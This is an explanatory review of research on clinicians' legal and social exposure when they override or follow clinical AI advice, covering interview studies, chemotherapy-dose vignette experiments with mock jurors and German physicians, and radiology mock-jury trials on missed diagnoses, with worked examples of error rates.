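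Every doctor said that they would be liable if a patient came to harm after a consultation involving the AI. The team also asked other clinicians, who had read the transcripts, who would be responsible for any harm. In 30 of 67 answers (45%), these reviewers named the clinician alone. In some of the other answers, they named the hospital, said it would depend on the harm, or called for an investigation. Responsibility is broader than liability, but the answers suggest that doctors may expect more blame than their colleagues would assign.

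The project also had a panel of five patient representatives review the scenarios. They did not know whom they would believe if the doctor and the AI disagreed, and wondered why a hospital would have an AI that its doctors did not follow. One said patients had always put their confidence in clinicians, and that if a machine contradicted the clinician, "I'm going to lose confidence all round."

The panel also considered a case in which a patient was harmed, national guidance was unclear and the patient had no strong preference. Its members expected people to blame the doctor whether or not the doctor had followed the AI, but particularly for rejecting its suggestion. Five people cannot show how common these reactions are, and they were discussing the scenarios as outsiders. Still, they described blame that a doctor who overrode an AI would face immediately, before any lawsuit.

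### When the record preserves the disagreement

If a physician's disagreement with an AI is recorded, a lawyer can ask about it later. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed 10 physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. They don't state which country the physicians worked in. The physicians imagined choosing a drug dose at a large hospital with an AI's help, and looked at a picture of an invented system built into the patient's record.

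One physician worried about how a documented decision to accept or reject an AI's recommendation would look in a lawsuit. If the physician had rejected it for not matching the guidelines, a lawyer could ask which guidelines, and then, "How well do you know these guidelines?" Another physician currently feels safer prescribing after recording a conversation with the patient's specialist. A third also consults specialists before prescribing, but did not know how to document a decision about an AI's recommendation.

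Mansi and Riedl kept their main questions broad and asked about "mistakes" without mentioning the law, so their wording probably did not prompt these legal worries. But only three of the ten physicians said they were unsure how an AI would affect the ways they protect themselves from lawsuits.

A member of the Shared CAIRE panel similarly said that if the record contained both the information the clinician had and the AI's decision, the clinician "wouldn't have much grounds" for blaming anyone else.

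### When the patient knows what the AI advised

A doctor can avoid explaining a disagreement to a patient by not mentioning the AI. The actors reported on this after 53 of the Shared CAIRE consultations, and in 41 the doctor had not told them about an AI. One obstetric doctor chose not to mention the AI's suggestion of a vaginal birth because it went against the doctor's own assessment and would have hindered the consultation. Most of the actors did not mind, but a few wondered what else the doctor had left out.

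Doctors cannot keep quiet in this way if the AI has already given the patient its advice. One Shared CAIRE doctor saw the pregnant woman with diabetes after the AI had recommended insulin to her. The doctor felt that a decision "had already been made", and that a patient who arrived with the tool's advice could make the job harder because the doctor would have to "backpedal".

An AI that agrees with the doctor can make the conversation with the patient easier. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports 2022 interviews about hypothetical cases with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family physicians at one health system in the Upper Midwest of the United States. One family physician described showing patients a computer's warning to persuade them to have more tests, so that the advice did not seem to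 be just the doctor's idea. The same warning would be awkward for a doctor who thought the tests unnecessary.

*Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?* (Huang, George and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 45 physicians about a hypothetical AI that would recommend antibiotics. Thirty worked at a hospital in Vellore, India, and 15 at Singapore's National Centre for Infectious Diseases. Patients at the Indian hospital do not take part in choosing antibiotics, and most physicians there saw no need to discuss the AI with them. One consultant asked, "Why should the patient know we're using AI?"

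### When the harm would be severe

One case that Stroud and colleagues presented involved a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. A family physician imagined talking to such a patient, judging that they were not acutely suicidal, and later learning that they had killed themselves. The physician wondered whether the AI's earlier warning would create liability. Even after a careful conversation and a reasonable judgment, the physician could still have to explain why that judgment differed from the warning.

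A psychiatrist in the same study saw a risk in following the AI too, saying that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Another family physician complained that a warning is useless without a counsellor to send the patient to. A doctor in that position could agree with the AI and still have to explain why they did not act on its warning.

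A senior cardiologist in Jordan described the same problem. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. Some had experience of AI or similar software, while others were mainly imagining future uses. The cardiologist said that if a patient did badly after an override and the AI had been right, "I will be asked why I did not follow it," but still expected to bear the responsibility if the AI was wrong.

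In an emergency, the first people to question an override may be colleagues in the room. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six health systems simulated cases of badly injured children. The participants had limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, and a simulated AI helped them in some cases. They worried that ignoring such a system in practice could make their team distrust them or lead to legal consequences.

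Mastrianni and colleagues also infer that stored recommendations could become evidence in a malpractice lawsuit, though they do not attribute this point to the participants.

These accounts make it plausible that severe harm increases the pressure, but none of the researchers compared severe cases with minor ones.

### When the person has little authority

A surgical resident in the trauma study expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. The resident assumed the AI's developers had trained it on the best available standard, but admitted having no idea how accurate it was. In Jordan, a doctor in the second year of emergency practice liked the idea of an AI that suggests missed diagnoses, and compared it to "a silent supervisor". Junior doctors might struggle to reject advice from an AI they see that way. A consultant surgeon in the same study worried that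 juniors would not feel able to question an AI that was confidently wrong.

A human supervisor can relieve some of this pressure. One junior doctor in Singapore told Huang and colleagues that if a senior clinician does not want to follow the system's recommendations, the junior goes along with the senior, who carries more of the legal responsibility. The junior then needs to justify the override only to the senior, if at all. But a junior who disagrees with both the senior and the AI has a much harder decision to justify.

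Nurses may face that situation often. An intensive care nurse in the Jordanian study described a doctor who follows an AI recommendation and gives an order the nurse thinks is wrong. Telling the doctor that the AI might be wrong "is not how it works here", the nurse said, adding, "Nurses carry risk but not authority." A senior oncology nurse said they could not evaluate an algorithm independently and would trust one the hospital had verified. For that nurse, disagreeing with an approved tool would presumably also mean disagreeing with the hospital.

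But the evidence from nurses is limited. The intensive care nurse was describing how hard it is to challenge a doctor, which was true long before AI. Neither nurse described needing a supervisor's permission to override software, and neither mentioned a hospital disciplining a colleague for overriding it.

### When the tool is mandatory or the law is unclear

Making a tool mandatory may change who is responsible for its recommendations. A senior resident in Singapore told Huang and colleagues that clinicians would be responsible as long as the AI was not a "hard stop" (a prompt they cannot get past without complying), because they could then choose whether to follow it. A senior consultant there thought the hospital would become liable if it made the tool mandatory. A consultant in India, however, expected the physician to be liable whatever system was in use.

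If the senior consultant is right, doctors could find it easier to defend following a mandatory tool. Overriding it might become harder, since they would also be departing from the hospital's chosen way of working. Junior physicians mentioned the time it would take to bypass recommendations they thought were inaccurate. The Singapore doctors had some relevant experience because their hospital, unlike the Indian one, already used a system that recommended antibiotics according to fixed rules.

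Legal uncertainty makes it hard to know what explanation would be good enough. None of the people Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed knew of any Jordanian legislation on clinical AI. A consultant psychiatrist said that without an answer about liability, every decision made with an AI felt "like standing on sand". Many participants said they would protect themselves by keeping to conventional practice, whatever the AI recommended.

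Uncertainty about the law is common in Britain too. Lawton and colleagues cite a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made using an AI. They contrast this with the unanimity of the Shared CAIRE doctors, but the results are compatible, because a doctor can be unsure how a court would divide responsibility and still expect to get most of the blame.

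### When the AI gives a directive

The doctors in Shared CAIRE generally preferred the format that gave them information without a recommendation. Several disliked getting a "black and white" answer when the question didn't have one, and one felt "freedom" in the consultation without an AI. A participant in the Jordanian study was comfortable with an AI that flagged an abnormal heart trace but not with one that chose a drug, saying that flagging "creates a conversation" and prescribing "closes it."

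A doctor can feel judged even when the software gives only information. According to the white paper, the remark about feeling "exposed" came from a consultation in the information-only format. A high risk score can imply a course of action even if the software does not recommend one.

Removing recommendations might also make decisions worse. In the trauma study, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when participants had both information and recommendations from the AI as when they had no AI. Information alone brought no statistically significant improvement. However, results with the two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly, so the study does not prove that the recommendations caused the improvement.

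### Clinicians who feel little pressure

Some clinicians treat an AI's output as one more piece of evidence to weigh and sometimes discard. One physician told Mansi and Riedl that using the AI was "pretty low stakes" for anyone who still exercised clinical judgment. If it offered three horrible options, the physician would do something else, "no harm no foul". Another would treat it like UpToDate, a reference work that doctors already consult. Nine of the ten interviewees said they would study the patient's information first and then use the AI's recommendation as a final check.

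A second surgical resident in the trauma study was much less worried, and thought that ignoring an AI would be hard but possible because doctors already disagree with test results and take them "in stride". Twelve of the 35 participants in that study said they had ignored the AI's recommendations. Some Shared CAIRE doctors were similarly relaxed. One did not mention the AI to the patient because it had not changed the consultation, and another compared it to a more junior doctor in the room who makes mistakes but can be helpful.

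In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, 54% said they would feel confident ignoring an AI recommendation they disagreed with. Among doctors who already used AI, the figure was 58%. Experience with AI may make doctors slightly more confident, or confident doctors may be more willing to use it.

None of these clinicians treats the AI as an authority. If it is comparable to a blood test or a junior colleague, a doctor who disagrees with it is doing normal clinical work and has no special duty to explain. That attitude protects a doctor from self-doubt, but a patient or a lawyer may still see the matter differently.

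### Written rules and reported fears

Few of the clinicians' fears refer to a written rule about overriding an AI. Clinicians mostly worry about what a lawyer, a patient or a colleague would ask. The legal rules that the researchers describe cover who is responsible for the final decision. In Jordan, the law holds prescribers accountable for their prescriptions, and in Britain, according to Lawton and colleagues, clinicians are right to think that they would probably be liable for harm. Neither rule holds a doctor who overrides an AI to a higher standard than one who follows it.

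The Federation of State Medical Boards comes closer to such a rule in its 2024 guidance, which asks physicians to document why they departed from an AI's recommendation. But Stroud and colleagues had finished their interviews two years earlier, so the physicians who worried about the suicide flag were not reacting to that guidance.

Some clinicians fear following the AI. One Shared CAIRE doctor asked, "Am I going to put my GMC registration on the line" for the model's statistics, and answered no. The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors in Britain, so this doctor feared being disciplined for trusting the AI too much. All ten physicians in Mansi and Riedl's study worried that doctors would rely on an AI without thinking critically. One gave the example of treating a patient for acid reflux on a computer's advice and missing a heart attack.

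Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research showing that physicians misjudge their legal risk but change how they practise because of the risk they perceive, and that policy changes do little to alter that perception. If that also holds for AI, doctors might feel no safer overriding a tool even after their hospital announces that they are free to do so.

### From stated concerns to behaviour

Fear of blame can push clinicians toward an AI's recommendation or away from it. Lawton and colleagues warn that it could make doctors follow an AI against their own judgment. Yet most of the physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed described disregarding an AI that disagreed with them, because it might expose them to additional liability, and many of the Jordanian participants would keep to conventional practice for a similar reason. Perhaps clinicians choose whatever seems easiest to defend, which could be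 a familiar guideline when one clearly applies and the AI's recommendation when none does.

The trauma study allows a rough comparison of what people said with what they did. Participants worried about whether they could ignore the AI, but in the 71 decisions where they stayed long enough for an incorrect recommendation to appear, they switched to the wrong answer only twice. In six more, they had not yet answered when the recommendation appeared and then chose the wrong option. In 51 decisions, they kept a wrong answer even after a correct recommendation appeared. However, they made these decisions online and alone, with no injured child to treat and no team whose trust they could lose.

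The Shared CAIRE doctors also showed some independence. In the format where the AI had already agreed a decision with the patient, the doctors could have signed it off, but all of them asked to see the patient. Lawton and colleagues do not report how many doctors followed advice they thought was wrong. Their evidence of algorithmic deference is doctors' accounts of feeling pressure, which does not show that they gave in to it.

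Asking whether someone would "follow" or "override" an AI may also be too simple. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud as they used a working AI model to choose treatments for real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the AI throughout, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, or "negotiated" by following one part and changing or delaying another. A clinician who gives the recommended fluids but a lower dose of the recommended drug has partly overridden the AI, and may not think of this as a disagreement that needs explaining.

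Sivaraman and colleagues also found that when the AI explained its recommendations, clinicians considered it more useful and felt more confident in their own decisions, but did not appear to agree with it more often. In interviews, clinicians could likewise express a strong fear of having to justify an override, even if that fear has little effect on how they treat patients. The fear could also affect their decisions without their noticing or admitting it, since few doctors would readily tell a researcher that they had given a patient the worse treatment to protect themselves. To detect conscious deference, researchers would need to know which treatment a clinician privately thought best, then see whether the clinician chose another one when an override became harder to defend.

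## Experiments on rejecting an AI's treatment advice

A clinician who worries about having to defend overriding an AI in court has to guess how a judge or jury would react. Legal scholars have tried to predict this from existing law, and researchers have tested those predictions by asking members of the public, and later some doctors, to judge a hypothetical case.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) expected negligence law to push doctors towards standard care and away from unusual AI advice. Their paper, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, works through eight scenarios and concludes that a doctor currently faces liability only for departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, quotes their conclusion that the "safest" legal use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory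 tool", which supports decisions the doctor would have made anyway. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought this could harm patients, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may refuse to give a higher dose than usual even when an AI correctly recommends it.

On this view, a doctor can safely override unusual advice and give standard care. Overriding standard advice and trying an unusual treatment is risky, but the risk comes from the treatment and would be the same without an AI.

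Price and colleagues thought the law might change quickly. HealthExec quotes them as saying that relying on an AI to depart from standard care would probably become a defence "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations".

### Four models and one chemotherapy case

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) sets out four models of how a layperson might judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. In the "follow AI" model, people blame doctors for rejecting the AI's advice. In the "follow standard care" model, which matches the prediction by Price and colleagues, they blame doctors for giving nonstandard treatment. In the "follow both" model, both factors affect blame. In the "discretionary" model, neither matters much, and people leave the choice to the doctor.

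To find out which model fits, they ran a vignette experiment, in which participants judge short written cases that differ only in a few chosen details. They took the case from Price and colleagues. A woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses Oncology-AI, a tool with all the relevant regulatory approvals, to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient comes to harm.

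The experiment used a 2×2 design with four versions of the story. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed or rejected that advice. Each participant read one version, chosen at random. A doctor who rejected one dose gave the other, so overriding standard advice meant giving the nonstandard dose. The table shows how reasonable the doctor should seem under each model.

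| What the doctor does | Dose given | Follow AI | Follow standard care | Follow both | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Standard | High | High | Highest | Similar |
| Rejects standard advice | Nonstandard | Low | Low | Lowest | Similar |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | High | Low | In between | Similar |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | Standard | Low | High | In between | Similar |

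Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision in similar circumstances. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

### The first test

Tobia and colleagues ran the experiment in March 2020, asking about 2,000 US adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit as mock jurors. They analysed the answers of 1,356 participants after excluding the rest, mainly for failing comprehension checks.

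The ratings fitted the "follow both" model. Accepting standard advice scored 5.77 on average and rejecting it scored 3.87, the only average below the midpoint of the scale. For nonstandard advice, accepting scored 5.09 and rejecting scored 4.55.

Whichever dose the doctor gave, it scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. The standard dose scored 5.77 with the AI's recommendation and 4.55 without it, while the nonstandard dose scored 5.09 with it and 3.87 without it. The standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than the nonstandard dose, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI.

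A doctor who overrode standard advice lost 1.22 points for disagreeing with the AI and 0.68 for giving nonstandard care, a total of 1.90. One who overrode nonstandard advice also lost 1.22 points for disagreeing but gained 0.68 for giving standard care, a net loss of 0.54. If the mock jurors had reasoned as Price and colleagues expected courts to, the second doctor would have scored higher for overriding the AI.

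Tobia and colleagues found little sign that these averages came from two separate groups, one that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care. The ratings in each version had a single peak, and 77% of participants scored the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint. The researchers concluded that negligence law was unlikely to undermine the use of AI in choosing treatments and might encourage it.

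### The test repeated in the United States and Germany

All three researchers also worked on *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. American jurors typically weigh testimony from experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion is often decisive. The German doctors in the study therefore represent these experts. The team added German laypeople to help separate the effect of being a doctor from that of being German.

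After exclusions, the team analysed answers from 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians at four academic hospitals. Participants imagined that the patient had sued, with laypeople acting as jurors and physicians as medical experts. The instructions stated that the treatment had definitely caused the harm, so participants only had to judge whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

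The study appeared in September 2026, but the team surveyed laypeople in 2023 and physicians in 2023 and 2024. *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, 2023) reported 2,753 responses in September 2023, close to the final 2,808, so the ratings mostly reflect attitudes from about three years before publication.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | US adults, 2020 | US laypeople, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 | German laypeople, 2023 |
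|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejects standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepts nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejects nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

The paper gives the German physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. This is evidently a misprint for 6.07, which fits the paper's statistical comparisons.

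The US laypeople's ratings again fitted the "follow both" model, but the differences were much smaller than in 2020. The AI's support raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. Rejecting standard advice therefore lowered the rating by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in 2020, and a doctor who did so still averaged 4.74, on the reasonable side of the midpoint.

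Tobia and colleagues had expected the opposite trend. They found that people's views of what is reasonable depend partly on what they think is common, and predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI spread. The comparison between 2020 and 2023 is rough, because the teams used different survey companies and excluded different shares of participants, about a third in 2020 and nearly half in 2023. Still, it does not suggest that the public is becoming harsher on doctors who override an AI.

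The German physicians were the most lenient group. They rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it, but rated a doctor 0.72 points lower for rejecting the AI's advice to give the standard dose. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that "follow both" describes the physicians' judgments best, but the evidence is inconclusive. Following the AI significantly raised the physicians' ratings, while giving the standard dose had no statistically significant effect, as the "follow AI" model predicts. However, with only 248 physicians spread over four versions, the study could easily have missed an effect of the dose.

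German laypeople gave more weight to standard care than to the AI. They were the only group to rate rejecting nonstandard advice above accepting it, as Price and colleagues would have predicted, but the 0.14-point difference was not statistically significant.

### What "equivalent" means

Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice in any of the three groups. People may still judge the two decisions differently, because a study can be too small to detect a difference that exists, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*.

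An equivalence test deals with this problem. Researchers first decide how big a difference would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that big in either direction. If so, they call the two results equivalent, meaning that any difference is smaller than the chosen limit. No test can show that the difference is exactly zero.

The test matters here because the claim that a doctor is no safer rejecting nonstandard advice than accepting it is a claim of no difference. Tacconelli and colleagues set their limit at half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), which is about 0.8 points for the US laypeople. All three groups passed the test, but the limit is wide, since the penalty for rejecting standard advice was only 0.71 points.

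For US laypeople, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting nonstandard advice to 0.36 points in favour of accepting it. A penalty for rejecting it as large as 0.71 points is therefore unlikely, but one half that size is possible. For German laypeople, the interval runs from 0.35 points in favour of rejecting to 0.06 in favour of accepting, so they probably impose almost no penalty.

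The result for German physicians is much less certain, with an interval from 0.12 in favour of rejecting to 0.67 in favour of accepting. They might therefore judge a doctor who rejects nonstandard advice almost as harshly as one who rejects standard advice, and the study would still have called accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equivalent.

In the 2020 ratings, the 0.54-point penalty for rejecting nonstandard advice was statistically significant, yet it also passed the equivalence test under the limit that Tobia and colleagues had set. Lakens points out that these findings are compatible, since a difference can be real but smaller than the size researchers have decided to care about. The first group of mock jurors did slightly prefer doctors who accepted nonstandard advice.

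### Why following the AI is not a general protection

Several accounts have turned these results into a simple rule that doctors protect themselves by following AI. A summary box in the 2021 paper itself says that accepting AI advice reduces liability even when the advice is nonstandard. In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia* (Buvat, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021), Herrmann, the head of a nuclear medicine department, asked whether the lesson was to follow AI advice in either case, and Stremitzer replied that "the short answer is yes".

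Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* applied the finding to radiologists, although the case concerned a chemotherapy dose. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on healthcare liability rules, also describes following the machine's recommendation as apparently safer from a purely legal perspective.

The 2020 ratings gave the rule some support, but the later ones give it much less. Among US laypeople, rejecting standard advice lowered ratings by 0.71 points and rejecting nonstandard advice lowered them by 0.13. The average, 0.42, could be misread as a general penalty for overriding an AI, but it describes neither situation well. Tacconelli and colleagues' conclusion could be misread in the same way, because they state that people judge doctors who reject AI advice less favourably before they distinguish standard from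 nonstandard advice.

When an AI recommends what most colleagues would do anyway, a doctor who overrides it departs from both the AI and normal practice, and participants in all three groups judged that more harshly. Part of this penalty has little to do with AI. In the US sample, 0.29 of the 0.71 points reflect the nonstandard dose, which a doctor might also have to defend after choosing it without consulting any software.

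Mock jurors gave a doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of five times the usual dose no more credit than one who accepted it. This is a little surprising, because the doctor who refused had an obvious justification in the standard of care, which the Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance treats as the proper ground for departing from an AI's advice. The ratings therefore give doctors no clear reason to defer to an unusual recommendation or to reject it for self-protection.

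The earlier calculation of how unequal penalties change a decision used *k* for the penalty for a harmful override and *m* for the penalty for harm after following the AI. The experiments suggest that *k* is larger than *m* when the AI recommends standard care and that the two are closer when it does not. They cannot show how many times larger *k* is, because a difference on a 7-point scale cannot be converted into a number of lawsuits or a sum of money.

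A higher rating after harm also does not mean a lower overall risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues separate the chance that a patient comes to harm from the chance that a court then holds the doctor liable, and their experiment concerns only the second. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a doctor has good reason to think that standard advice is wrong for a patient. Accepting it carries a 40% risk of harm and overriding it a 10% risk. If courts held doctors liable in 20% of harmful acceptances and 30% of harmful overrides, the doctor's total risk of liability would be 8% for accepting and 3% for overriding. An override can therefore be safer for the doctor even if jurors dislike overrides. Later in the interview, Stremitzer likewise said that it would be rational for a doctor with strong reason to think the AI wrong to reject its advice.

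### From a rating to a verdict

The patient was harmed in every version of the story, which makes overrides look worse than they often are. As Tobia and colleagues note, the AI's advice was correct when the doctor rejected it and wrong when the doctor accepted it. No participant judged a doctor who had prevented harm by rejecting wrong advice.

Neither study included a doctor who had no AI, so the ratings can't show whether people punish doctors for overriding an AI or reward them for following one. An older experiment with computer decision aids suggests that people may reward doctors for following. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors after a bad outcome. Participants found less fault with doctors who had agreed with the aid, or followed it against their own opinion. They found roughly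 as much fault with doctors who had defied the aid as with doctors who had not used one. If people judge doctors who use AI in the same way, a doctor who overrides it loses some protection from blame but is no worse off than a doctor without AI.

Participants in both AI experiments also read a short text, heard no experts and did not deliberate with other jurors. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) came somewhat closer to courtroom conditions by sending adults a filmed malpractice trial about possible appendicitis. Using a decision aid did not affect whether mock jurors thought the doctor had met the standard of care. But among the doctors they held liable, jurors punished those who had defied the aid more harshly than those who had followed it.

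*Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, an earlier conference abstract on the project (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), reported that rejecting a recommendation to operate did make an unfavourable verdict more likely. The published article deserves more weight, and its results suggest that rejecting a machine's advice may affect the punishment more than the verdict.

Nobody knows at what reasonableness rating a juror would find a doctor negligent, so a drop from 5.45 to 4.74 could change many verdicts or hardly any. Most lawsuits settle before a jury decides them, and a US judge can end a case early if nobody could reasonably dispute that the doctor gave standard care. A doctor who rejects a fivefold dose may therefore face much less legal risk in practice than an average rating of 5.03 suggests.

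Both experiments used the same cancer case and an established tool, so people might react differently to a new product, a less extreme dose or an emergency. The German physicians may also have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts. Experiments in radiology have tested how mock jurors respond to missed diagnoses.

Neither team tested whether a good explanation helps a doctor who rejects an AI's advice. A doctor who rejected the standard dose because of something in the patient's history might seem far more reasonable than one who gave no reason. Buvat, a medical imaging researcher, asked in the interview whether explaining a decision might change a doctor's liability, and Tobia said that would be an interesting question for a similar study. Stremitzer wanted doctors to record their disagreements with an AI even when they follow it, mainly so that developers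 could learn where doctors and the AI regularly disagree.

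## Mock-jury experiments on missed diagnoses

A research group at Brown University has asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who overlooked an abnormality on a scan. The jurors' judgments are closer to a verdict than the scale ratings used in the chemotherapy experiments. Every doctor in those experiments had an AI, but in one version of each Brown case the radiologist had none. The researchers can therefore test whether jurors judge a radiologist more harshly for wrongly rejecting an AI's finding than for making the same mistake without AI.

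According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the group chose radiology because AI is more established there than in other areas of medicine. It used invented cases because most real claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that few legal precedents yet exist for how AI might change malpractice liability in radiology. Missed diagnoses are a realistic subject for mock cases because they made up most of the radiology lawsuits that Leonard Berlin studied in Cook County, Illinois, in 1995, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

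### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published their first experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults whose main language was English. *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed lung cancer. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died.

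The team randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of their case. In one, the radiologist had no AI. In the others, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Everyone answered one yes-or-no question, which Xi and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family who brought the lawsuit.

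| Share of participants siding with the plaintiff | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and participants knew its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI flag raised the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 points for the cancer, compared with having no AI. Compared with an AI that had also missed the abnormality, it raised the share by 22.9 and 15.2 points. Chance would not easily explain any of these four differences.

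The radiologist's defence was barely helped when the AI made the same mistake. The share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff fell by 6.3 points for the bleed and 1.7 points for the cancer, and neither difference was statistically significant.

More than half of the participants sided with the plaintiff even when there was no AI, so the flag worsened the defendant's already poor position. Berlin had explained that such cases are hard to defend because jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once someone points it out, and they struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. An AI flag may strengthen the bias, because jurors learn that a machine picked out the abnormality at the time.

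Participants could blame only the radiologist. A real plaintiff might also sue the hospital or the company that made the AI, and a jury could then divide the blame. That might not help the radiologist much. The 2025 article by Patil and colleagues, which Bettelheim cites, noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors or health systems.

### A change from older decision aids

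These results are nearly the opposite of Pezzo and Pezzo's. In their study, a computer aid could protect a doctor from blame, and defying it did not increase the blame. In the *NEJM AI* experiment, the AI could increase the blame on a radiologist and gave hardly any protection from it.

Pezzo and Pezzo also found that medical students judged the doctors less harshly than undergraduates did, but accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers. Doctors may therefore have a fair idea of how laypeople will see an override, even if they disagree with that view.

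In a filmed mock trial about appendicitis by Arkes and colleagues, the doctor's use of a diagnostic aid affected the punishment but not the verdict. According to their conference abstract, the researchers sent the film to 1,000 adults and received usable answers from 655. In half of the eight versions, the doctor used the aid, a score that estimates the likelihood of appendicitis from the patient's symptoms. The patient scored either 7, which makes appendicitis probable, or 4, which does not.

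In the published results, jurors tended to side with a doctor who operated on a patient with many symptoms or did not operate on one with few, whether or not the doctor had used the score. The finding about punishment comes from the 249 jurors who held the doctor liable.

The appendicitis score may have mattered less than an AI flag because it only adds up symptoms that jurors have already heard described. An AI that flags a bleed seems to add a separate observation, much as a second radiologist would. People may also trust AI more today than they trusted medical software twenty years ago. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show which explanation is right. For example, the appendicitis jurors watched a trial, while the radiology jurors read a short text.

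### What the error rates mean

Bernstein favours the explanation based on trust. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he suggests that people have "magical thinking about AI" and overestimate its accuracy. If so, learning about the AI's mistakes should make them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicted it.

The team used two error rates. The *false discovery rate* is the share of an AI's flags that are wrong, and the *false omission rate* is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Participants who read that the AI had flagged the abnormality learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, while those who read that the AI had missed it learned that its false omission rate was 1%.

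An invented set of 1,000 brain scans shows how one AI can have both rates.

| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flags the scan** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **AI clears the scan** | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The AI flags 100 scans and is wrong about 50 of them, so its false discovery rate is 50%. It clears 900 scans and is wrong about 9 of them, so its false omission rate is 1%.

The AI finds 50 of the 59 bleeds (85%) and correctly clears 891 of the 941 scans without one (95%). It is much better than a coin toss, although its false discovery rate of 50% can make it sound like one. Half of its flags are false because bleeds are rare. Mistakes on about 5% of the normal scans produce 50 false flags, as many as the bleeds it finds.

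Both rates therefore depend on the patients as well as the software. If half of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed and the AI were just as good at telling which ones did, its false discovery rate would fall to about 6% and its false omission rate would rise to about 14%. A lawyer who quoted a rate from a hospital with very different patients could badly mislead a jury.

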